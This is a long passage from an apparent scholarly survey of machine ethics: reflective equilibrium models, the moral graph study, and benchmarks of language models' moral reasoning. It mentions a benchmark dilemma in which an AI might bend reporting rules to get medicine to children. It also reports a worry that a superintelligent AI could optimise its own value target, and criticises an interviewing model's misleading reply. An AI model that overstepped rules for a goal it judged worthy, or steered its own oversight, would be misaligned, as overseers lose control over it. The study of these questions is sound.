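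*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) also apply Horty's theory of reasons to machines that learn by trial and error. Both use his *default theories*, which, like the logic that Horner's team describe, combine facts with default rules and a priority order among them. A rule's premise counts as a reason for its conclusion when the premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules already adopted. In simpler default theories, the priority order is the same in every situation, but Horty also allows it to depend on the context, which matters for the most serious philosophical objection to learning from cases.

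### Does a reason always count the same way?

Jonathan Dancy's *particularism* holds that a consideration that counts in favor in one case can count against in another. If he is right, the verdict on Parker doesn't show how equal standing will count in Price's case, and a machine can't safely carry anything over from one case to another. GenEth and Horty's account of precedent both assume the opposite, since they fix in advance whether a feature counts for or against.

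One reply is to describe the features more finely. Pleasure in a friend's success can be one feature, which counts for an act, and pleasure in a stranger's suffering another, which counts against it. When users' verdicts contradict each other, GenEth prompts them to draw such distinctions. A default theory can keep the general rule that pleasure is a reason in favour and add a second rule that undercuts the first when someone takes pleasure in another's suffering.

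A particularist will answer that the exceptions have exceptions. Enjoying a villain's suffering in a film seems harmless, unless perhaps the audience has begun to cheer for torture. It may be impossible to list every exception. A machine with a narrow job can work with an incomplete list, provided it can recognise an unusual case and ask for help. But GenEth can't distinguish two cases with the same coding, however different they are in life. It discovers the missing feature only after an ethicist has given the two cases conflicting verdicts.

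Some programs are closer to Dancy's particularism. Anderson and Anderson describe one by Bruce McLaren that takes a new dilemma in engineering ethics and finds the past cases and principles relevant to it, but leaves the verdict to the user. Marcello Guarini trained a neural network to classify acts of killing and letting die as acceptable or not, depending on their motives and consequences. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes a model by Howard and Muntean that combines particularism with virtue ethics, which concentrates on an agent's character. A network like Guarini's doesn't need a stated principle, but it couldn't provide a reason if the respondent at step 2 asked for one.

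### When the precedent is wrong

If the committee had decided Parker's case the other way, ranking the proposer's unhappiness above equal standing, it would have to count as half every later request that upset somebody and had only the requester's equal standing in its favour. It could avoid this in some cases by finding another factor on the requester's side, but the ranking would remain unless the committee overruled the decision.

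Courts have rules about who may overrule whom, but the robot's two parents may have equal authority. Even when it is clear who has authority, someone has to notice that a decision was wrong, and nothing within a consistent set of bad decisions shows that they are bad.

Correcting GenEth is easier in practice, because an ethicist can edit or delete a case and let the program learn a new principle. But the program can't determine which of two contradictory verdicts to give up, and it accepts both if they are consistent. Anderson and colleagues compare their method to reflective equilibrium. In their programs, however, a new verdict can change the principle, but the principle never counts as evidence against a verdict.

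## A formal model of reflective equilibrium

In the method of reflective equilibrium, people start from the judgements they already hold, then revise their judgements and principles in light of each other. As Beisbart and Brun recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024), the philosopher Nelson Goodman first proposed the method as a way to justify rules of inference. John Rawls named it and used it to defend his theory of justice.

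The starting judgements can be general as well as particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* points out that Rawls thought people have considered judgements at every level of generality. "Everyone has equal standing" could therefore be something a person already believes or a principle she tries out to explain her other beliefs.

*Narrow* equilibrium involves only judgements and principles. *Wide* equilibrium, which Norman Daniels described in 1979, also includes background theories from subjects such as psychology and economics. For example, someone who learns that people's verdicts on trolley cases depend on the order in which they see the cases has a reason to distrust her own verdicts, even if they fit her principles.

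None of this determines whether to give up the verdict or the principle when they conflict, and a program needs a rule for that. Paul Thagard's early approach treated coherence as a problem of satisfying constraints. Claims that support each other should be accepted or rejected together, and claims that conflict should not. A program looks for the division into accepted and rejected claims that satisfies the most important constraints. Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023), in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, mention work by Yilmaz and others that uses Thagard's theory to design an artificial ethical adviser. But these models put everything into one network, with no separate theory to check the judgements against.

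### The model

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, keep the two apart. Their model starts from a *dialectical structure*, which consists of a finite pool of sentences, the negation of each sentence, and the valid arguments that link them. The pool and the arguments stay fixed. A person's state has two parts that can change:

- Her *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. They can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they may conflict in less obvious ways.
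- Her *theory* is a set of sentences from the same pool, called its principles. It must be fully consistent, and its *content* is everything that follows from it.

Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good a state is. *Account* (A) measures how well the theory's content matches the commitments. Let N be the number of sentences in the pool, leaving out the negations. Each sentence adds a penalty of 1 if the theory contradicts a commitment or fails to imply it, and 0.3 if the theory implies something on which the person has no view. Then:

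A = 1 − (total penalty / N)²

*Faithfulness* (F) uses the same formula to compare her current commitments with her starting ones. She incurs a penalty of 1 for each starting commitment that she has dropped or reversed, and none for adding new ones. *Systematicity* (S) rewards theories that imply a lot from few principles:

S = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences in the content)²

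The overall score is a weighted sum, in which the three weights add up to 1:

Z = α<sub>A</sub>A + α<sub>S</sub>S + α<sub>F</sub>F

The person first picks the theory that gives the highest Z with her present commitments. She then keeps that theory and picks the commitments that give the highest Z with it. She repeats both steps until neither changes anything, breaking ties at random. The process always stops, because no step can lower Z and the pool is finite.

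### One round of adjustment

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences about trolley cases. The same structure fits the surname argument:

- *a*: Adams's requests count in full.
- *b*: Baker's requests count in full.
- *p*: Parker's requests count half.
- *e*: Everyone's requests count in full.

Here *e* implies *a*, *b* and the negation of *p*. The proposer starts with *a*, *b* and *p*, and has no view about *e*. With Freivogel's weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, two of the theories she could choose score as follows:

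| Theory | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* alone | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| *a*, *b* and *p* as three principles | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |

The first theory contradicts her about Parker, for a penalty of 1, and implies *e*, on which she has no view, for a penalty of 0.3, so A is 1 − (1.3/4)², or 0.894. The second fits her verdicts almost perfectly but needs three principles. No other theory scores higher than *e*, so she adopts it.

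With *e* as her theory, she should now accept *a*, *b* and *e*, and she has three options for Parker:

| Parker's requests | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still count half | 0.938 | 1 | 1 | 0.966 |
| No view | 0.994 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.991 |
| Count in full | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

She changes her mind about Parker, and another round makes no further changes. She has rejected one of her three verdicts because it conflicted with a simple principle that explained the other two. GenEth could not overturn a verdict this way.

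Whether that is progress depends on the example. In Freivogel's trolley version, the person first judges that a bystander may divert the trolley from five people towards one. Because the numbers are the same, she gives up that judgment and accepts that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone, but many people would rather keep the original judgment.

The result also depends on the weights. When Freivogel tried weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the list of three verdicts scored 0.946 as a theory and *e* scored 0.926. The proposer therefore turns her verdicts into principles, rejects *e*, and stops at a score of 0.95 with Parker's penalty intact. She would have scored 0.994 if she had adopted *e* and changed her verdict on Parker at the same time, but she never finds that state because she adjusts her theory and her commitments in turn.

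### How often the process finds the best state

Beisbart and colleagues tested how common such failures are. They ran the process on a structure with seven sentences, starting from 500 random sets of commitments. It ended in a best-scoring state 95% of the time, and 88% of the time when they varied the weights at random instead. Of these best-scoring end states, 75% in the first test and 65% in the second also met the stricter condition of *full* equilibrium, in which the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else.

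One of their examples starts with four commitments, one of which implies that another is false. The process drops whichever of those two fits less well with the rest, as one would hope. In another example, two opposed theories explain the starting commitments equally well, and chance determines which one the person ends up with.

A single small structure is weak evidence, and later tests were less favorable. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran the original model and three variants under a much wider range of conditions. The chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* reports that 76% of the original model's end states were best-scoring, but the process could reach only 49% of all best-scoring states from the starting points they tried.

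The original model compares every possible theory and every possible set of commitments at each step. No person could do that, and neither could a computer if the pool were large. Two of the variants search only among states close to the current one. Their success rates were 33% and 45%, and fell as the pool grew. That is discouraging, because a limited search is most needed when the pool is large. The results depended so heavily on the set-up that Freivogel and Cacean drew no general conclusion about how well any of the models performs.

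They also describe a flaw in the measure of systematicity, which gives any theory with one principle the maximum score of 1, however little the theory implies. *Trivial Endpoints*, an appendix to their report, counts how often the best-scoring state is a single commitment and a matching theory. An example would be a person whose only moral commitment is that Adams's requests count in full. This happened in about 1% of cases in the original model and 8% in a variant that doesn't square the penalties.

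### Do different starting points lead to the same end?

In his main study, Freivogel asks whether people who start with different commitments end up agreeing. He generated 13,000 random structures with seven sentences each and ran the process from two starting points in each. The sentences were abstract symbols without moral content.

He counted only runs that ended in full equilibrium, since a critic can't blame the method for people who haven't finished applying it. That is fair, but it leaves out nearly half of the runs. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (27%) both led to the same one.

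Agreement did increase in a weaker sense. Two sets of commitments are *compatible* if they could all be true together, given the arguments in the structure. Among the pairs that reached full equilibrium, 7% were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. Of the pairs that started compatible, 17% became incompatible. This can happen when the only theories that cover both people's commitments are very complicated, so each person chooses a simpler theory that contradicts the other's.

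Systematicity appears to drive the agreement:

| Weights (A, S, F) | Same end state | Compatible at start | Compatible at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% |

People who care a great deal about simplicity have fewer theories to choose from, so they agree more often. But they already share a standard for theories. Someone who thinks morality is complicated would have no reason to adopt the first row's weights just to agree with them.

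Freivogel then tried every possible starting point in 30 structures. Each structure had 2,186 starting points, of which a median of 870 reached full equilibrium. Those that did ended in a median of only 22 different sets of commitments. He takes this as an answer to critics who say the method lets people justify anything.

However, the critics are nearly right about single sentences. In all 30 structures, every sentence appeared in some full equilibrium and its negation appeared in another, so someone could justify any verdict in the pool or its opposite, depending on their starting point. Freivogel replies that people who find that others have reached a different equilibrium should doubt their own and reflect further. That may well help, but people in the model never meet, so the simulations provide no evidence that it would.

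In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter reach a more pessimistic result with a rival model. Even though their model guarantees that each person reaches an equilibrium and restricts how people deliberate, they find it "surprisingly difficult" for a community to settle on a few equilibria. Lohse (2023), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, uses Beisbart and colleagues' model to study a narrower question, whether citizens with different moral doctrines could each be justified in accepting the same political conception of justice.

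### A coherent set of bad commitments

The oldest complaint about reflective equilibrium is that it may only tidy up people's prejudices. The surname example shows how easily this happens in the model. Add a fifth sentence to the pool:

- *k*: Requests from people whose surnames begin with P count half, and everyone else's count in full.

This implies *a*, *b* and *p*, and conflicts with *e*. The proposer starts with the same three verdicts and the same weights as before (0.55, 0.35 and 0.10). As a theory, *k* scores 0.992 and *e* scores 0.944, so she adopts *k*. She then accepts *k* as a commitment, rejects *e*, and reaches a score of 1, the highest possible. Without *k*, she had scored only 0.994 after giving up her prejudice.

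Critics often attribute this to sticking too closely to starting judgements. Beisbart and colleagues answer that how conservative the method is depends on the weight of faithfulness. Lowering that weight doesn't help here, because faithfulness plays no part in the choice of theory. By the model's measure, *k* is as simple as *e*, and it fits her verdicts better, so it scores higher whenever account has any weight.

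Wide equilibrium offers a better defence. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that the structure could include arguments that are valid only given some background theory. If a background theory ruled out *k*, the proposer would adopt *e* again, though only narrowly, since *e* would score 0.944 and her list of verdicts 0.936. This works if the theory has independent support. A factual theory could show that people whose surnames begin with P are no different from others in intelligence, honesty or need. To rule out *k*, it would also have to include the claim that surnames themselves don't matter, which the proposer denies.

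Another defence is to restrict the pool. Beisbart and colleagues consider excluding sentences with artificial predicates like Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. "Surname begins with P" looks similarly arbitrary as a basis for moral standing. But the same predicate is useful for arranging a filing cabinet, so ruling it out here takes a moral judgement about relevance. Whoever chooses the pool has to make that judgement before the process starts, so the model leaves out the hard part of universalizability (feature 3).

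A fixed pool also prevents anyone in the model from thinking of something new. People could refine the principle of equal standing to cover persons but not all their wishes only if the refined principle was in the pool from the start. Beisbart and colleagues present their model as a proof of concept and expect later versions to relax many of its simplifications, but a version that could generate new principles would be a very different program.

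To keep the number of settings low, Beisbart and colleagues also left out how strongly a person holds each commitment. Suppose the proposer begins by accepting *e* as well as her three verdicts, because she believes in equality but makes an exception for Parker without noticing the conflict. Then *e* and *k* get the same score, and the model chooses between them at random. Most people would want to know which belief she holds more firmly. Beisbart and colleagues say that strength would be straightforward to add. Adding it would break the tie, but it would also make a confident bigot's views harder to change.

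The rest of the surname argument fits the model less well. A theory accounts for a commitment only by implying it, so the model can't represent the respondent's claim at step 4 that one reason outweighs another. Beisbart and colleagues suggest allowing arguments that aren't deductive, but leave this for later work. A correction like step 6 has to be in the structure from the start. The model also has only one person, so nobody can demand a reason, as the respondent does at step 2.

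### Is training a language model a search for equilibrium?

Jonker and colleagues want people and machines to seek equilibrium together. In their example, a person and a software agent try to negotiate fairly with another party. The machine might store principles as rules or measures of fairness, and judgements as a set of past decisions that people found acceptable. Either partner can raise a problem, but the person has the final say over any change. Jonker and colleagues hold that wide equilibrium is not, and is not meant to be, anything close to an algorithm. But Beisbart and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that a narrow version can be an algorithm, at least for a set of seven sentences.

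Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, suggests that companies training language models may have arrived at something like wide equilibrium without intending to. A model first absorbs many contradictory moral opinions from its training text. Its developers then filter these opinions using selected examples and ratings from people, and test the results. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the model also criticises its answers and rewrites them to fit a written list of principles.

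The resemblance fails at the most distinctive feature of reflective equilibrium, which is revision in both directions. Brophy acknowledges that current methods often lack this, and that a model may interpret its constitution flexibly but can't amend it. In the terms of Beisbart and colleagues, the constitution is a theory that stays fixed while training adjusts the commitments to fit it. If a proposer wrote *k* into the constitution, the resulting model would discount Parker's requests, and nothing in the training would count that verdict against *k*.

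The comparison is an analogy, and Brophy himself calls it a heuristic. His hope that it can also lend moral justification to the results of training is harder to accept. If reflective equilibrium justifies anything, it does so because someone has compared her principles with her judgements and was prepared to give up either. To turn the analogy into a method, developers would have to specify which of a model's verdicts count as evidence against a principle, how much evidence is enough to change it, and who decides. They can already rewrite a constitution between models. If they did so because a verdict had convinced them that a principle was wrong, the developers would be the ones practising reflective equilibrium, and the model would only have supplied the case.

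## The moral graph: recording which values people come to find wiser

Beisbart and colleagues' model of reflective equilibrium has one person and a fixed pool of sentences. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) collect values from hundreds of people, then ask them which changes from one value to another would make someone wiser. They call the result a *moral graph* and want developers to train language models on it. They want the graph to record what people value now, as a poll does, and also moral learning.

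### From an interview to a card

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria people use to make choices that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might want a place that is open and suits an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it concerns something she cherishes. Single words like "honesty" are too vague, since people who value honesty attend to different things. One person checks how strong her evidence is, while another looks for ways her words could mislead.

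A *values card* therefore has a title, a short summary and a list of what the person attends to. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, interviews participants and writes the cards. Each participant picks one of three requests to ChatGPT. In these, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and another user asks what weapons the rioters of January 6 used. The participant says what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the participant offers a rule or a slogan, GPT-4 asks what good thing it protects, when they have lived by it, or what someone they admire would attend to. GPT-4 then drafts a card, which the participant can correct.

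In one published interview, a woman began by saying that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. GPT-4 eventually drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that other religions were false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate hers. GPT-4 replied that the card would only guide ChatGPT's conversations with her. She refused again, then finally accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", but the card does not include that condition.

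GPT-4's reply was also misleading. The goal was a single model for everybody, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same study. The woman had made a claim about which religion is true, and the interview turned it into a fact about what matters to her.

### From cards to arrows

One value is *wiser* than another in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it with other concerns.

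People find this hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 writes a story about someone who makes the change. For the change from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", it first names what both values are about, which is achievement and personal growth. It then explains what the person has come to understand and how each item on the first card changes. In the story, the narrator used to force himself to keep to routines and felt exhausted, until a chat about astronomy led to hours of happy research.

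Each participant reads three such stories and says whether the narrator became wiser. If a majority agree, the graph gains an arrow from the first value to the second, labeled with a context such as "When motivation is an issue". Some pairs of values have no arrow between them. For example, participants did not find either igniting curiosity or fostering a healthy family environment wiser than the other, because moving between them only changes the focus.

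### How a value held by few can win

Klingefjord and colleagues find the winning values in each context with PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them and gives more weight to links from highly ranked pages. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* explains why. Suppose Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Alice trusts Betty's judgement on this subject, so we might count Alice as supporting Carla's value too.

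For an invented example, suppose 100 people say what a machine should attend to when it decides how much weight to give people's requests:

| Value | People who hold it | Arrow to | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the peace | 35 | Equal treatment | 0.095 |
| Rewarding effort | 30 | Equal treatment | 0.095 |
| Following procedure | 20 | Equal treatment | 0.095 |
| Equal treatment | 12 | Hearing each person out | 0.336 |
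| Hearing each person out | 3 | None | 0.380 |

In a standard version of PageRank, each value passes 85% of its score along its arrow and shares the other 15% equally among all five values. A value with no outgoing arrow shares its whole score this way. Let *s* be the amount each value receives from this sharing. The first three values receive nothing else, so they score *s* each. Equal treatment also receives 0.85*s* from each of them, so it scores 3.55*s*. Hearing each person out scores *s* plus 85% of 3.55*s*, or about 4.02*s*. The five scores add up to 10.57*s*, which must equal 1, so *s* is about 0.095.

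The value of hearing each person out wins, although only three people hold it and only one arrow points to it. Keeping the peace would have won a simple vote.

But the result depends on the last arrow. In the study, 500 people judged three stories each and the graph had 100 arrows, so each arrow rested on an average of at most 15 judgements. In the example, the value held by three people wins if eight of 15 readers accept the last story, but equal treatment wins if only seven do. The Meaning Alignment Institute acknowledged a possible trade-off between wisdom and democratic legitimacy, and proposed a setting for how far along a chain of arrows a vote should count.

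### What the participants thought

The project was one of ten that OpenAI funded from nearly 1,000 applications (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024). The participants were representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation, and took a median of 15 minutes. Nearly all (97%) ended up with a card, and merging duplicates left 85 values in the graph.

In the survey that followed, 89.1% felt well represented. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed people their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought theirs had ended up in a fair position. An appendix describes this as people endorsing the winning value over their own, which is a stronger claim, because someone can think the result is fair and still prefer their own value.

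For comparison, two groups of 300 used Pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's statements. The moral graph did better on every relevant question, although some of the difference may be because its participants enjoyed a long conversation about themselves.

The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that Republicans and Democrats often started from different values and agreed that a third value was wiser than either. However, its search counted a case whenever one Republican and one Democrat had voted this way, so it doesn't show that most members of each party agreed. Participants were also judging how ChatGPT should answer the girl, and they still disagreed about abortion.

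Some evidence suggests that the method can find values held by people with relevant experience. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and their most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of these conversations. As the researchers added more arrows, this value rose in the PageRank order, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. We would expect this result if these participants know more about the subject, but the evidence comes from only one value.

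### The surname argument as a moral graph

Suppose the proposer tells GPT-4 that requests from people whose surnames begin with P should count half. This is a rule, so GPT-4 asks what good thing it protects. Her answer at step 3 might lead to a card called "Feeling at Home", about being at ease among her neighbours. The card would leave out the penalty, though nobody had argued against it. The Meaning Alignment Institute expects this kind of result even from white supremacists, whose underlying value might be protecting their community. Leaving out such views may help people agree, but the graph contains no judgement that the penalty was wrong.

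The respondent's card might be "Equal Standing". If most readers accept a story about someone whose focus moves from feeling at home to equal standing, the arrow points in the same direction as step 4 but has a different meaning. The respondent was weighing two considerations, while the arrow means that someone who attends to equal standing no longer needs to attend to feeling at home. A third card that balanced the two would be closer to what she said.

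The graph doesn't record steps 5 to 7. A statistic about mime isn't a value, so neither the claim nor its correction gets a card, and deleting step 6 leaves the graph unchanged. The graph can't represent an undercut either, because its arrows connect values, and step 7 attacks an inference. GPT-4's story contains a reason for preferring one value to another, but the graph keeps only the requests, contexts, participants, values and arrows.

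The method does better at letting people add new values. Contexts also help with universalizability (feature 3), since a value can win in one context and lose in another only if the contexts differ. But a language model writes the contexts, so it chooses which differences to mention. Participants also cannot dispute the definition of "wiser" (feature 7), as a utilitarian might by saying that a wiser person is one whose choices produce more welfare, whatever she attends to.

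### Learning or persuasion?

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the stories, and that more work is needed on how easily a convincing story sways people. They instruct GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. One could test the effect of this by writing equally good stories in the opposite direction. For example, a narrator might drift from hobby to hobby until discipline lets him finish something. If other participants accepted that story too, the original votes would mainly show that GPT-4 writes persuasively. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest eventually replacing the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations.

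Other experiments give reason to worry about persuasion. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), advice about sacrificing one life to save five influenced participants' verdicts whether or not it came with an argument. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes a chatbot instructed to make strict people's moral judgements more lenient and lenient people's stricter. The study had only 53 participants, of whom 47 returned for a follow-up. If a chatbot can move people in whichever direction it is told to, their change of mind is poor evidence that the new view is wiser.

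It would help to know whether the changes last. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) points out that a temporary shift is hard to distinguish from outward compliance. But a lasting change could still result from manipulation.

The arrows can also form a cycle, in which people judge B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C. The study found one small cycle and ignored its arrows. Finding only one is weak evidence of agreement, because 85 values form 3,570 pairs and 100 arrows cover less than 3% of them, which left few opportunities for a cycle. Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles on questions where one group must win and another lose. In those cases, they would hold a vote or give people separate models. In the surname dispute, separate models would let the proposer's machine go on discounting Parker's requests.

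The Meaning Alignment Institute also hopes that a superintelligent AI could one day add its own values and arrows to the graph for people to check. A commenter on the forum post *New paper on aligning AI with human values* warned against letting this become a feedback loop in which the AI optimises its own target. The Institute had already set three conditions. The AI must be unable to make arbitrary changes sound wise, people must still be able to check its reasoning, and a long series of acceptable steps must not lead to a bizarre result. The last condition addresses a worry similar to Toby Ord's about a series of selves that each approve of the next. No experiment has yet shown that these conditions can be met.

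### Richer models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the moral graph part of a larger programme for what they call *thick models of value*. They argue that a preference ranking can't distinguish a value from an addiction or a fad. Such a ranking also leaves out people's reasons, as does the utility function that June Ku's program would output.

Edelman and colleagues find plain text too loose for stating values. If a student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction to be helpful might support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas. They want a format that restricts what counts as a value, much as grammar restricts what counts as a sentence. It might require that a value be part of living well, that a norm have a basis in a community's practice, or that a new value correct an error in an old one. They also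 suggest using formal theories of moral reasoning to supervise how language models reason, as well as their final answers. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical. The moral graph is one of their main examples, but it lacks a record of why one value is better than another, which they ask for.

The "Habermas machine" of Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) instead helps a group agree on a text. People write down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafts statements that the whole group might endorse. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner. The participants then criticise the winning draft, and the machine revises it. At this stage a respondent could point out that the mime figure is false, a correction the moral graph has no way to record. But the final statement shows only what the group can accept,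 not whether anyone has learned anything. Edelman and colleagues, who include Tessler and Bakker, also warn that free text lets in political slogans.

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the moral graph study or a test of a model trained on its results. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* raised $5,550 to fine-tune an open-source model as the next step. The study's participants judged only the process and the graph, and the Meaning Alignment Institute expected them to be less satisfied once a moral graph had consequences some of them disliked.

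## Language models: moral argument learned from text

GPT-4 could conduct the moral graph's interviews because it already followed moral talk well enough to ask what lay behind a slogan. It had learned to predict text, including a great deal of argument, and OpenAI had then adjusted it using people's ratings of its answers. Nobody had given it rules for rebutting or undercutting an argument. A model trained this way may have acquired a semantics for moral argument that nobody designed, or it may have learned only which sentences usually come next in a dispute, without tracking which conclusion depends on which reason.

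An early attempt to learn morality from text used verdicts alone. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, a language model trained on a very large collection of people's moral judgements about everyday situations. A user typed in an action, and Delphi returned a short verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". It often agreed with people about ordinary cases, but users soon found that a few extra words could reverse its verdicts. For example, adding that a terrible act would make everybody happy could turn condemnation into approval. Delphi gave no reasons, so nobody could see what had gone wrong.

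### How good are the arguments?

Current models give reasons at length, so researchers can grade the reasons as well as the verdict. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) built *MoReBench* to do this. It contains 1,000 dilemmas averaging about 200 words each. In some, a person wants advice, perhaps about whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others, an AI has to act for itself, as when a research system could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. For each dilemma, one of 53 experts in moral philosophy listed at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid, and a second expert reviewed the list. This produced 23,018 criteria with weights from −3 to 3.

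A model's score is the share of the total weight that it gets right. Suppose the surname argument had three criteria: an answer should point out that a surname is no reason for a penalty (3), should question the mime figure (2), and should not recommend the penalty (−3). An answer that made the point about surnames and didn't recommend the penalty, but accepted the figure, would get 6 of 8 points, or 75%.

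Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models on half of the dilemmas, including versions of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. They mainly graded the working that a model produces before its answer, although for closed models they usually had only a summary of that working. These are the shares of criteria that the models satisfied:

| Type of criterion | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
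|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% | 69.1% |
| Sets out its reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% | 71.0% |
| Explains how considerations bear on each other | 47.9% | 26.9% | 65.1% |
| Helps the person decide what to do | 50.1% | 27.0% | 71.1% |
| Avoids harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% | 72.0% | 85.5% |

The models did worst on the third row, which is the closest to what the respondent does at step 4. In a case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that pupils who rely on the tutor may think less for themselves and so play worse in the next tournament. A smaller version of GPT-5 noticed this. The scores were almost uncorrelated with results on mathematics or coding tests, so general problem-solving ability doesn't seem to carry over straightforwardly.

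There are reasons not to take a score of 50% as a failing grade. Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write high-quality analyses of 30 of the dilemmas, and these averaged 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Another group argued equally carefully for the opposite conclusions and averaged 0.55. The criteria didn't favour one side, which is encouraging, but even a good analysis evidently leaves out much of what somebody else would have included. The grading is also imperfect. Another language model does it, and its agreement with human graders was about 76 on a measure where 100 is perfect.

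A further 150 dilemmas tested whether models could reason within five moral theories, including Scanlon's, when asked. The models scored about 65% when told to reason as followers of Kant or Bentham, and 57–58% for Aristotle's ethics of character and David Gauthier's theory of morality as a bargain. This bears on feature 7 because a language model could help the utilitarian and the follower of Scanlon each explain whether the proposer's unhappiness counts as a reason. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues' program couldn't do this because it had Scanlon's standards built in. But a model that can follow either theory on request may still have no grounds to prefer one of them.

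Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the low scores come largely from the test. They gave models the same task as the experts, writing a list of criteria, and measured how much of the human list each model's list covered. On 100 of the dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0%, GPT-5.4 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.6%. When the same models analysed the dilemmas instead, they scored between 68% and 72%.

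So the models seem able to list most of the considerations that philosophers think matter. They can do this by including everything that might be relevant, but an analysis also requires selecting considerations and connecting them. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the experts' criteria with its lists but scored only 54% with its analyses. In the surname argument, it might list equal standing, unhappiness and the accuracy of statistics, but fail to identify that the accuracy of statistics has no bearing on step 3.

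Zhu and Lazar also found problems with the experts' criteria. Some combined two demands, such as requiring a solution to be both suitable and humane. Others applied to only one line of argument, although the instructions had asked for points that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the public dilemmas and proposed more general wording for those that were too narrow, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models changed 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

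This large effect shows how much these scores depend on wording. But the rewritten test barely distinguishes between models. GPT-5.4 scores 89.9 and Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scores 89.0. The scores seem more likely to be close because the new criteria are easy to satisfy than because small models reason about morality nearly as well as large ones. The rewriting was meant to keep only what most good answers would contain.

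Zhu and Lazar also found many points that only the models listed, more than twice as many as only the experts listed. The largest group concerned framing and practical advice, and Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of this may not count as moral content. They think current models can identify and weigh considerations in tidy written dilemmas, but they don't claim to have shown that the models reach their verdicts for the right reasons.

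### Arguments under questioning

The respondent in the surname argument attacks the particular argument she has just heard, which is harder than earning credit for mentioning the items on a checklist. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) automates a version of this. A model gives its verdict on a dilemma and its reasons. A judge model identifies which of Walton's argument schemes the reasons fit, and turns that scheme's critical questions into questions about the case. A model that had argued as the proposer does at step 3 might be asked why she couldn't be just as happy if she got over her dislike. The model answers each question, and two judges decide whether its claims are reasonable to believe, bear on the conclusion, and give enough reason to accept it.

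Henselmans and colleagues put nine models through this procedure with 200 dilemmas that have no obvious answer. They ran it separately on the model's reasoning before the verdict and on the justification it then presented to the user:

| Model | Average quality (0–1) | Defences with at least one failing grade | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | Reasoning encrypted |
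| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 79.0% |
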